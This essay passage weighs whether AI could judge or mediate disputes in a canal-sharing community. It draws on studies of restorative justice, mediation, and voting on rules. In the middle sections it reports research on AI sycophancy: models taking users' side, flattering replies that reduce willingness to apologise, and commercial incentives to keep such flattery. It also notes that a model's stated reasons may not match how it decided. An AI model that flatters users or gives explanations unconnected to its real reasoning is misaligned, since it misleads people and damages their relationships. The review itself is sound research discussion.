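Language models can disagree sharply when a question is open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer when the person breaking it could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising one party rather than ruling on a dispute, and judges might disagree about the question too. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had both followed the law in every version of the car accident case. Farmers who chose an arbiter for its perfect record on clear rules could also be choosing its views on questions they had never discussed.

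Some judges already consult AI on unclear wording. One US appeals judge asked a model whether installing a sunken trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet fit for this work. A superintelligent arbiter might be. But two such arbiters could know everything about the canal and still disagree about the father if they weighed the rule's wording against its purpose differently.

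### What the canal can tell an arbiter

Much of what people call local knowledge is information that an arbiter could obtain:

| What the syndics know | How an arbiter could learn it | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| When the water arrived and who took it | Flow meters and sensors on the gates | Why somebody opened a gate |
| How the canal has treated similar cases | Records of past hearings | Quarrels the syndic settled without writing anything down |
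| What a farmer can afford and whether he usually keeps the rules | Testimony and payment records | Things people tell a neighbour but not an official |
| How much leniency the farmers will accept this year | Surveys and votes | Views they form only when they hear a real case |

Sensors might even provide information that the farmers now have to gather for themselves about whether their neighbours obey the rules. Under a rotation, the next farmer usually waits near the gate for his turn, so he can watch the man before him with no extra effort. Ostrom noticed that people who keep watch also learn how many of their neighbours obey the rules, which helps them decide whether to go on obeying. An arbiter with a sensor on every gate could publish the share of turns that ended on time. If it was 97% last month, each farmer would know that others were obeying the rules too.

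The same sensors would have caused trouble in Yamanaka. The inspectors could overlook the missing trees because nobody made them write a report. An arbiter with cameras in the forest would have recorded every theft and needed either permission to ignore the thefts or a rule that excused them. The villagers might not have been willing to vote for such a rule, because announcing that hungry people could take wood would have encouraged everyone to claim to be hungry. The inspectors' leniency worked partly because nobody had promised it. An arbiter might also be clever enough to keep quiet, but then the villagers would have to trust it to decide which crimes they heard about.

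The arbiter might also miss some testimony that the syndic would get. A neighbour may tell the syndic privately that the upstream farmer has been drinking since his wife died, and expect the syndic to be lenient. She may not want to say so to a system that keeps records. The arbiter could promise confidentiality, and some people find it easier to confide in a machine than in someone they will meet at the market. The farmers would have to try the arbiter to find out whether people confide in it.

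Better information doesn't settle whether a 72-year-old counts or how much leniency is enough. An arbiter could list such open questions and suggest answers, but that would leave open who should choose among them. It could also try to predict the farmers' choice. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether AI can predict what ordinary people will consider reasonable. Suppose the arbiter correctly predicts that 60% of the farmers, asked today, would reject the father. At a meeting, some might change their minds after hearing from a widow whose sons have left the valley. A more sophisticated arbiter could predict that too, but the farmers still wouldn't have decided anything, and the widow wouldn't have had the chance to persuade them.

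### A judge without reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi argues that even an AI that predicted a good judge's decisions perfectly would be unfit to judge. Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can work out exactly what a human judge would write, and a "syntax monster" that does the same from patterns in earlier texts. Both reproduce, word for word, the judge's ruling that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only talk about particles and the monster can only talk about how often certain characters appear together, so neither gives him a reason to pay. Afrouzi thinks people are entitled to decisions that rest on the right reasons, and that AI can't provide such decisions because it always works from correlations or causes.

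This objection is stronger than a complaint about errors, because a perfect record wouldn't answer it, but it doesn't apply to every part of judging. A flow meter has no reasons either, and that doesn't matter because it is only there to show when the water arrived. If the arbiter concludes from a scratch on the hinge that the gate jammed, the farmers need to know whether its evidence is reliable, but they don't need it to have a view about justice.

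Applying a rule requires reasons, but the monster lacks them only because Afrouzi stipulates that it can only match patterns. Afrouzi still has to show that every AI is like that. The Martian could describe a human judge's brain entirely in terms of particles, yet Afrouzi doesn't conclude that human judges have no reasons. So describing an AI in terms of correlations doesn't by itself show that it has none.

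Volokh's check for prejudice, in which testers change one detail of a case, also works with details that ought to matter. If the upstream farmer had phoned the syndic before opening his gate, the arbiter should rule differently. GPT-4o passed a small test of this kind when its decisions changed with precedent but not with sympathy. The model's own explanation would be weaker evidence because, as Eric Posner warned in his lecture, the reasons an AI gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. He also said that judges' published reasons often differ from how they decide. Afrouzi could reply that the right pattern of rulings still isn't the same as having a reason. That may be true, but the farmers would find it just as hard to establish that a syndic had one.

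The objection is much stronger against an arbiter that fills gaps by prediction. Suppose it tells the farmer that his father doesn't count because 60% of his neighbours would say so. The arbiter is forecasting a decision the neighbours haven't made, and the farmer could fairly ask them to vote on it.

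## Whether AI can help people in conflict go on living together

Suppose an arbiter works out exactly what happened at the stuck gate and orders the upstream farmer to pay for half the lost crop, and he pays the same day. The neighbour may still think he is a thief, and he may think the neighbour made too much of a rusty hinge. Within weeks they will have to share water again. Relational repair means restoring enough trust for them to do that, and a correct verdict doesn't guarantee it.

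### What repair consists of

Repair usually involves acknowledging the harm, apologising for it, making up for it and coming to trust each other again. Researchers can measure each of these, some more easily than others:

| Part of repair | On the canal | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The upstream farmer admits he took water that was his neighbour's | Ask both men how responsible they feel, before and after |
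| Apology | He says he is sorry and the neighbour believes him | Ask the neighbour whether he got an apology and whether he thought it sincere |
| Restitution | He pays for the crop or gives back the water | Compare what he promised with what he delivered |
| Renewed trust | The two men swap turns again | Ask whether the neighbour expects it to happen again, and count swaps and complaints over the next year |

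An arbiter would be best at restitution, since it can calculate the loss and order payment. It could also establish the facts, which might make it easier for the farmer to admit what he did. But it can't order the neighbour to trust him, and a forced apology is worth little. Restitution, admission, apology and trust don't always go together, either. In Ellickson's study, the rancher's neighbour turned down replacement hay partly because he preferred to be owed a favour.

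Satisfaction with mediation is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that a relationship has been repaired, because a farmer can like his mediator and never speak to his neighbour again. Reoffending rates are more reliable, but they don't distinguish neighbours who have reconciled from those who avoid each other.

### When offenders meet their victims

In a restorative justice conference, an offender and a victim sit in a circle with their families and friends. A trained facilitator, often a police officer, asks the offender to describe the crime and the others to describe the harm it did. The group then tries to agree on how the offender can repair the harm. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten randomised trials of these conferences in Australia, Britain and the United States,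 with 1,879 offenders. Most of the comparison cases went through the criminal justice system in the usual way.

Over the next two years, offenders assigned to a conference had fewer new convictions (or, in one trial, arrests). The average effect was small, at 0.155 standard deviations, but nine of the ten trials found a reduction. The exception was a trial with young property offenders in Canberra. Strang and colleagues suspect that conferences did serious harm to the Aboriginal offenders in that trial, whose reoffending rose sharply. The results apply only to people who are willing to meet, because offenders and victims had both agreed to a conference before the researchers assigned them.

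The differences in what victims said were much larger:

| Trials | Victim received an apology: conference / comparison | Victim thought it at least somewhat sincere: conference / comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Canberra, violent crime | 72% / 19% (both Canberra trials) | 58% / 11% |
| Canberra, property crime | 72% / 19% (both Canberra trials) | 55% / 10% |
| London, robbery | 100% / 14% | 79% / 11% |
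| London, burglary | 96% / 7% | 57% / 7% |

In Canberra, 45% of violence victims in the court group said they would harm the offender if they had the chance, compared with 9% in the conference group. Across both Canberra trials, 18% of victims in the court group expected the offender to do the same to them again, compared with 5% in the conference group. This is about the closest these trials come to measuring renewed trust.

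The evidence on victims is weaker than the evidence on offenders, because the researchers randomised cases or offenders and then interviewed whichever victims they could reach. In London they interviewed victims in 59% of the conference cases and 42% of the comparison cases. The missing victims are unlikely to explain a gap in apologies as big as 96% to 7%, though some of that gap is almost automatic, since conferences make room for an apology and courts generally don't.

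Among the Canberra victims who wanted money, nearly the same share received it in the conference group (16%) as in the court group (12%). So the victims in the conference group seem to have gained mainly from forms of repair that an arbiter can't order.

Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, studied Make-it-Right, a San Francisco programme for teenagers who would otherwise face felony charges, most often for theft or burglary. The district attorney's office randomly assigned 99 teenagers to the programme and 44 to ordinary prosecution. Those who completed the programme were never charged. Police rearrested 43% of the prosecuted group within six months, and assignment to Make-it-Right lowered that rate by 19 percentage points. After four years the difference was 27 points. These estimates include everyone assigned to the programme,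 although only 53% completed it. Because the sample was small, the true six-month difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 35 points.

Some of this benefit may have come from avoiding prosecution. Shem-Tov and colleagues cite research in which people accused of minor non-violent offences reoffended less when prosecutors dropped the case. Rearrest rates also don't show whether a teenager and the person he robbed could live on the same street. When a victim didn't want to attend, someone else took their place, often a person who had suffered a similar crime. The teenager could learn from that meeting, but it couldn't restore trust between him and his actual victim.

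### Mediation instead of trial

The disputes in Maryland's small claims courts are more like the one on the canal. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared survey responses from people there who tried to settle on the day of their trial, usually with a volunteer mediator, and people whose trials fell on days when no mediator was present. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that someone who tried to settle had a 65% chance of saying the issues were fully resolved, compared with 45% for someone who went to trial without help. The people who tried to settle were also more likely to say they had taken responsibility.

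The researchers phoned people again, on average a little over four months later. Those who had tried to settle reported a better relationship with the other side than the trial group, but reaching an agreement made no detectable difference to the relationship. This suggests that talking mattered more to the relationship than reaching an agreement, which fits Fuller's view of mediation as a way to change how the parties see each other. Agreements did seem to keep people from returning to court. The chance that someone would go back to enforce the outcome within a year was 21% after a mediated agreement or similar settlement, and 42% in all other cases.

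The follow-up reached only 166 of 402 people, and only about 2% of those in the original survey were in dispute with a neighbour. People weren't randomly assigned to the groups either. Everyone in the first group had agreed to try to settle, while some of the people who went to trial might have refused.

A smaller Maryland study covered criminal cases, mostly between people who did have a continuing relationship. Resolution Systems Institute reports that the study compared 78 cases that one county's prosecutors had sent to community mediators with 128 similar cases from another county. According to the Maryland Judiciary's *Impact of Mediation on Criminal Misdemeanor Cases*, the mediated cases were almost five times less likely to return to criminal court within a year. But prosecutors had chosen cases they thought suitable for mediation, and the two counties may differ in other ways.

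These studies mostly compare a guided conversation with a court process, so they support mediation over verdicts. None compares human mediators with AI, so they don't show whether a person or an AI should mediate.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI mediators with human ones. They had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller argued by text about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

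In every dispute, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered to them, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 by getting what they valued. If either side walked away, the seller got no bonus. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, another online worker mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. The human and AI mediators had nearly identical instructions, and both could see which issues mattered most to each side.

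| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Opportunities at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The difference in impasse rates wasn't statistically significant. If the type of mediator made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time.

The AI did change the tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the anger, fear and sadness in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after. There was no significant fall around the human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where an AI would have intervened. However, another language model scored these emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear. A seller can also write more politely while staying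 just as angry.

The AI's suggestions were much more specific than the human mediators'. In one dispute it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews. A human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise. When buyer and seller cared about different things, disputes with an AI mediator tended to end with more combined value for the two sides than those with a human, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

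The human mediators had no training, and their disputes ended in impasse slightly more often than disputes with no mediator, so they were easy to beat. Many village mediators have no training either, but they know the people and the place. A larger problem is that the seller had no history with the buyer and would never meet them again. He lost a few dollars by walking away, whereas a farmer who walks away from his neighbour still has to share the canal with him. The experiment gives some reason to think that GPT-5, which is no longer among the best models, can keep a written argument civil and find a deal, but it doesn't show that AI can repair a relationship.

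Other tests have similar limits. In *SoCRATES* (2026), for example, AI mediators handle a wide range of conflicts, but language models play all the people in them.

### An AI that hears only one side

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared professional mediators with a system built on GPT-4o, but only in preparing people for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students imagined a quarrel with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, and each discussed it for eight to ten minutes with either a professional or the AI. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the AI was better at working out what the students wanted.

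However, 37% of the AI's messages affirmed the student in some way, compared with 19% of the professionals'. On a five-point scale, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI and 0.36 points less important after talking to a professional. The AI may have made them less willing to compromise. In a second experiment, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge people more, and the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so neither experiment shows whether anyone would have reached a better settlement.

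Much larger experiments suggest that flattery does make people less willing to repair a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice and similar questions. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

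They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that told them they were wrong. Those who read the flattering reply were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version of the AI were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, and 25% more convinced that they had been right.

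In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Telling participants that the advice came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, which is worrying if the adviser has a reputation for being nearly infallible. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that recognising flattery doesn't give much protection against it.

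The experiments compared only flattering and less flattering advice, so they don't show that AI advice in general damages relationships. They also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later did it. Flattery comes from how developers train a model, so a superintelligent AI could presumably avoid it. But participants trusted the flattering version more and were more eager to use it again, so companies have a reason to keep the flattery.

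These results strengthen Tang and Green's case for one AI that both farmers share. An AI that talks to them together can't easily tell both men that they were right. It could still flatter each man if they talked to it separately, so sharing an AI isn't enough.

Who chooses the AI may matter too. A farmer who picks his own adviser will tend to like one that agrees with him, while farmers who share a canal and choose together would have more reason to pick one whose settlements last.

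Private conversations can still be useful as preparation. In Make-it-Right, a coordinator spent about five hours preparing each teenager and two or three more with the victim and the teenager's family, before a conference that lasted about two hours. In an older trial in Pennsylvania that found no fall in reoffending, police officers ran conferences that averaged 43 minutes. The two programmes differed in many other ways, so preparation may not explain the difference in results. Preparation also takes a lot of time, and Bergen and Kraus cite a survey in which mediators had no substantial conversation beforehand in 34% of civil cases and 61% of family cases. An AI that asked hard questions could have those conversations with both farmers on the same evening.

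### An apology with help from a machine

An apology can still have value when someone had help preparing it. Before a Make-it-Right conference, each teenager had to finish an apology letter, and the coordinator gave them questions such as what they would do differently and how they could make amends. They then read the letter aloud to the victim. An AI could ask the upstream farmer the same questions. If he worked out the answers himself and told them to his neighbour, the AI would have given the same kind of help as the coordinator.

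If an AI writes the upstream farmer's apology for him, his neighbour has less evidence that he is sorry, because the effort of finding the words is part of that evidence. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as partly written with AI. The messages tested included a short apology from someone whose suggested changes to a group's event plans had been unpopular. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) had 261 people judge writers before and after learning how much AI had helped with the writing. Afterwards, readers generally found the writers less trustworthy and caring, especially in personal messages. They said the writing seemed less sincere and showed less effort. People who knew more about AI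 minded less, so this reaction may fade as AI use spreads.

These readers were judging messages in an experiment and did not have to decide whether to forgive someone who had cost them a crop. But victims of real crimes often doubt apologies even when no AI is involved. In the London burglary trial, 96% of the conference group received an apology, but only 57% thought it sincere. Victims would probably be less likely to believe an apology they knew an AI had written.

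If the farmer hid the AI's help, his neighbour might believe the well-written apology. But if many farmers did this, people would start to doubt every written apology, including those that took someone all evening to write. They might then trust only apologies made in person, like the ones the Make-it-Right teenagers had to give.

A mediator can also make an apology less convincing by bargaining over it. In the jersey dispute, GPT-5 proposed that the buyer post a brief apology while the seller took down the review and gave 20% store credit. This is a reasonable trade between strangers who want no further dealings with each other. But a farmer on the canal who apologises in return for a smaller payment gives his neighbour little reason to think he is sorry. An AI mediator there might do better to settle the payment first and then let the farmer decide whether to apologise.

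The AI may need to apologise too, for example if it wrongly told the neighbour that the gate had never jammed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines whether a system without feelings or moral agency can make meaningful amends for its mistakes. The neighbour would probably value an apology more if it came from the people who chose the AI, since they can decide whether to keep using it.

### Whether the mediator has to be a neighbour

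A syndic who mediates between two farmers stakes some of his own reputation on the settlement, since he can vouch for the upstream farmer's honesty. If that farmer doesn't pay, he also lets down the syndic, whom he sees every week. The other farmer may accept less than he wanted because the syndic asked him to and once helped him with a harvest. An AI could remind the upstream farmer to pay, but he wouldn't be embarrassed about letting it down.

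The trials of human mediation don't test how much this matters. Their results suggest that a respected neighbour isn't necessary, since restorative conferences often had a police officer as facilitator, and the Maryland court used whichever volunteer was there that day. An outsider can have an advantage if all the local candidates are related to someone in the dispute. But restorative conferences also include the offender's and victim's families and friends, who can supply the pressure and memory that the facilitator lacks. An AI mediator could invite them too.

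### A trial with real neighbours

A randomised trial could answer much of this. Researchers would recruit neighbours with real disputes over water, noise, boundaries or animals, and ask both sides to agree beforehand to whichever of three procedures they were assigned. Some pairs would get a trained human mediator, some an AI mediator and some a binding AI verdict. If either kind of mediation failed, the same human forum would decide the case, so that both mediated groups faced the same consequence for not settling.

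Comparing the two mediated groups would show whether it matters who mediates, and comparing the AI mediator with the AI verdict would show whether mediation itself helps. Half of the human mediators could be people the parties already knew and half strangers with the same training, to test whether local standing helps. Everyone would know from the start whether they were dealing with an AI. In the jersey experiment, participants learned this only afterwards, and people who have to live with the result might react differently.

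Interviewers who didn't know which procedure each pair had used would question both sides before the process, just after it, and again after three months, a year and two years. They would ask about responsibility, apologies and fear of a repeat, and record behaviour such as keeping promises, swapping favours or calling the police. The researchers would count every pair in its original group, even if it dropped out, because leaving out the failures would make any procedure look better than it was.

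The trial would have to be much bigger than the experiments so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Maryland's (65% versus 45%), researchers would need about 95 disputes per group. For a difference like the one in the jersey experiment, where the impasse rates were 47% and 58%, they would need about 340. If they lost touch with as many people as the Maryland researchers did, they would have to start with more than 800 per group. A single canal wouldn't have that many disputes, so the trial would have to cover many towns.

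If neighbours got on as well after AI mediation as after human mediation, the canal community could use an AI mediator and still repair relationships. If they also got on as well after an AI verdict, repairing relationships would be a poor reason to insist on mediation. If they did best with a mediator they already knew, the syndics would have a strong case for continuing to mediate.

Even this trial could miss a gradual loss of people's ability to settle quarrels themselves. Two farmers who use an AI mediator today grew up watching other people settle quarrels, and may still know how to apologise without being prompted. To find out what happens when everyone who shares a canal relies on AI for years, researchers would have to assign entire communities to one procedure or another, then observe how people handle quarrels without consulting the AI.

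## Who makes the shared rules when an outsider settles disputes

A forum that settles disputes in public also makes rules, a little at a time. When the syndics decide who pays for the crop below the stuck gate, the other farmers learn what to expect when their own gates stick. Christie valued conflicts partly because they clarify norms in this way. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, wanted the results of disputes to be "generally known in the community", because people can differ in how they read a rule they made together.

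### How a verdict becomes a rule

Suppose the ordinances forbid taking water out of turn but don't cover who bears the loss when a gate sticks. Nobody notices the gap until a gate sticks during a drought and two farmers bring the dispute to the syndics. The syndics have to settle it, so they decide that the upstream farmer must pay because it was his job to maintain the gate. The farmers who came to watch tell the ones who didn't, and by the next summer most of them have greased their hinges. Then a flood jams another gate with branches. Its owner says grease wouldn't have helped, and the syndics agree. After a few such cases, the farmers have a rule about stuck gates, with an exception for floods, whether or not anyone has written it down.

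The syndics could have filled the gap differently, and the farmers would then have changed their habits in other ways:

| Who bears the loss | What the farmers probably do next |
|---|---|
| The owner of the gate | Grease their hinges and replace old gates, if they can afford to |
| The neighbour below | Check the gates above their own before the water comes, or store water |
| Everyone, through a common fund | Pay the guard to inspect all the gates, and take less care of their own |

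A superintelligent arbiter could choose among these the same afternoon and send its ruling to every farmer's phone. It could forecast the effects far better than the syndics, so its first choice would probably be better than theirs. But when syndics choose badly, farmers complain to them in the fields and can vote them out at the next election. If the arbiter filled a hundred gaps in the rules over ten years, the canal would have a hundred rules that no farmer had proposed. Even if the rules were good, farmers might not follow them as willingly as their own.

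### The same fine, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people cooperate more under a rule they have voted for. They had 276 students at Brown University play a game much like the one Ostrom used for her two herders. The students sat at computers in groups of four, and a random member of the group was their partner in each round. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A student's payoff in points depended on both players:

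| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Cheat, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Cheat, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, a student always earns more by cheating. With the fine, a student earns more by cooperating if the partner also cooperates, but has to be about 94% sure the partner will do so before cooperating is worth the risk.

In some groups the computer counted the votes. In others it ignored them and decided at random whether to impose the fine, and the students knew which had happened. A group that votes for a fine may simply contain more cooperative people, so Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman compared students who had voted the same way. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round under the fine:

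| | The group voted for the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The researchers ran more sessions with 148 students to check whether the vote mattered only because it told students that their partners wanted to cooperate. This time, students got some information about the votes even when the computer had ignored the votes. Among students who had voted for the fine and knew that at least one other person had too, 62.5% cooperated when the computer imposed it. That is well below 82%, so the information seems to explain only about a fifth of the gap.

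Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the same data with a different method, but didn't find it in a new experiment where people added up numbers. Some groups voted on whether to be paid for each correct answer, while a computer decided for others, and voting didn't change how many sums people got right. The canal is more like the game with the fine, because a farmer waiting for his turn needs to worry about what others are doing, while someone doing sums for pay doesn't.

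This gives some support to letting farmers choose their rules, but it doesn't mean they have to write them. The researchers invented the fine, and each group of students only accepted or rejected it. Farmers might get much of the same benefit by voting on a rule drafted by an AI.

### A quota in the forest

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, studied 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia who depend on a real commons. In groups of eight, each villager chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood in an imaginary forest. Gathering firewood caused soil to wash into the river, which spoiled everyone's water. A group earned the most if everyone chose one month, but purely selfish villagers would have ended up choosing six. In the early rounds, when the villagers could not talk to each other,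 they chose a little over four months on average.

Nine of the groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but the experimenters gave them a government quota of one month. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection in each round, and the inspector took 100 points for every month over the quota. On average, each extra month added only 6.25 points in fines. In theory, that was enough to bring selfish villagers down from six months to five.

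The quota worked at first. Gathering fell to an average of 2.6 months in the first three rounds, but it was back up to 4.1 in the last three. By then the villagers were earning 366 points a round, down from 403 just before the quota. The groups that could talk averaged 3.5 months, and their earnings rose from 370 to 471 points and stayed up.

Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the quota had crowded out the villagers' concern for each other. In four of the five quota groups, people ended up choosing almost exactly what a selfish person would. The fifth group did the opposite and earned 641 of a possible 645 points a round, and one exception like this matters when there are only five groups.

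Unlike the other groups, the quota groups had an outside rule and couldn't talk. No group had both the quota and the chance to discuss it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an outside rule does harm in a community that still holds meetings. We can also learn little from it about an arbiter that sees everything. If everyone else kept to one month, a villager who took a second would gain about 43 points. With an inspection every round, he would also get a 100-point penalty, so even a selfish villager would have a reason to obey.

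### Fines that people set themselves

Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner ran a series of experiments on talk and fines at Indiana University. Eight students shared a resource that paid well if they all held back and badly if they didn't. Ostrom reports how much of the maximum they earned under different conditions:

| What the students could do | Share of maximum earnings | After the cost of fining |
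|---|---:|---:|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | −3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 62% | – |
| Fine each other without talking | 39% | No gain left |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |

Some students who had been fined took revenge on whoever they suspected, usually people who used little of the resource. When groups could talk, they mostly kept their promises, and an angry remark about an unknown "scumbucket" was often enough to make a cheat comply again.

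The researchers then invited experienced students back and let six groups decide how much each person should use, whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups adopted fines, from 10 cents to a dollar. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The two groups without fines earned 56% and broke what they had agreed to do in 42% of their decisions.

The difference may not be due to the students' having written their own rules, because the four groups chose to make an agreement and may have been more cooperative from the start. The random override in the Brown experiment avoided this problem. The evidence for fines is also weaker than the evidence for talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment with a more realistic payoff structure, in which informal agreements increased cooperation but fines didn't,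 whether or not people could make such agreements.

Evidence from real canals supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. Ostrom cites a study of 48 irrigation systems in India by the economist Pranab Bardhan. Where a government agency allocated the water, villagers often broke the rules and tended to pay less into the village fund. Farmers who said most farmers had made the rules had a better opinion of the rules and of how well their neighbours obeyed them. Making the rules together may have had this effect, or farmers who already got on may have been more likely to make rules together. Canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules, so local control wasn't enough by itself.

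None of the three experiments had a judge. Everyone knew exactly what counted as taking too much, so there was nothing like a stuck gate to argue about. An arbiter that applied the farmers' own ordinances wouldn't be imposing a rule as the Brown computer did. The more gaps it fills in those ordinances, the more relevant the experiments become. A better test would give groups a vague rule and let disputes arise. In some groups the members would settle what the rule meant, in others an AI would, and in others the members would vote on the AI's answer. Researchers could then count how many people kept to the answer.

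An outsider can also help a community make better rules without setting them. The villagers of Loma Alta in Ecuador were clearing native trees from a high fog forest to grow a plant whose fibre they used for hats. They didn't know that the trees caught fog water that fed the stream they irrigated from. Visiting researchers and local students spent a summer measuring this water, and one researcher estimated that the village lost 2 million litres a year for each hectare cleared. The villagers then voted to turn 1,000 hectares into a reserve. On the canal, an AI could similarly work out why gates stick and what farmers would lose under each possible rule, then leave the choice to them.

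### One public source of judgments

The best argument for letting an arbiter fill the gaps is that a community may need a single clear answer more than it needs to write the answer itself. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, explain why with a model of two buyers and a seller who can cheat either of them. Cheating is still profitable if only the cheated buyer stops buying for a while, but not if both do. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so neither can tell when the other will join a boycott. An institution can solve this problem without police by announcing which acts count as cheating.

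Farmers could do something similar by all refusing to swap turns with anyone the arbiter had found cheating, because one farmer's refusal would hardly matter.

People lose something by joining a boycott on someone else's behalf, so they will join only if the announced judgments are close enough to their own. Suppose a farmer would lose 30 by joining, but the threat of a boycott would collapse for good if he stayed out. If the threat prevented everything he considers wrong, it would spare him losses of 100 over the coming years. He would join if the arbiter agreed with him on 80% of these wrongs, since the threat would then spare him 80, but he would stay out if it agreed on only 20%, since that would spare him only 20.

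Hadfield and Weingast derive the features such an institution needs. Its judgments should be public, clear, stable and consistent with each other, and one authority should settle any ambiguity. It should be neutral, and its reasoning should be general enough for people to predict how it will treat new cases. People also need a chance to present evidence and arguments, because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation.

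A superintelligent arbiter that published its reasons could do very well on this list, in some respects better than Valencia's judges, who confer too quietly for the crowd to hear. Farmers could ask it in advance how it would rule if a gate stuck, and each would know that his neighbours could get the same answer. That matters because a farmer who joins a boycott relies on the others to see the case as he does. But the reasons would have to be simple enough for farmers to use. If a ruling ran to 400 pages, they would have to ask the arbiter about every new case, and they couldn't easily tell whether it was still following its earlier reasoning.

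But the model only compares having a shared authority with having none, and Valencia already has a court that sits in public and makes final rulings. The argument for an arbiter is therefore much stronger on a canal where nobody can agree who should judge.

The model also assumes that ordinary people do the punishing. An arbiter that depends on farmers to boycott cheats has to keep its rules acceptable to them, or the boycotts will fail. An arbiter that can lock a farmer's gate remotely doesn't need their help, so it loses this reason to listen to them. Hadfield and Weingast note that even with boycotts, the rules need to serve only the people whose help is essential. If nobody ever swaps turns with a poor farmer at the end of the canal, his refusal to swap threatens no one, and the arbiter could ignore his interests without losing its authority.

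### One arbiter for many canals

One AI would probably serve thousands of communities. It could apply each canal's own ordinances where they were clear. Where they didn't cover a dispute, it would have to rely on its own reasoning, and if it reasoned consistently, similar canals would get the same rule about stuck gates. In the contract experiment at Vanderbilt, GPT-5 gave the same advice every time on a question where another model almost always disagreed. If a popular arbiter favored one answer that consistently, it could settle an open question the same way for everybody.

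Ostrom thought no single set of rules could suit all the irrigation systems in a region. Some long-lasting systems divide water by fixed shares, some by the order in which farmers take it and some by the area they irrigate. Similarly, making a gate's owner pay may be sensible where gates are steel, but a common fund may be fairer where they are wooden and swell every spring.

A superintelligent arbiter could take this into account and might fit its rules to each canal better than farmers who copied the next village. So uniform rules aren't inevitable. The greater danger is that the arbiter's mistakes would affect every canal. If it wrongly concluded that a common fund makes farmers careless, it might reject the idea everywhere, leaving no working example to show that it was wrong. A hundred separate forums would make more mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one.

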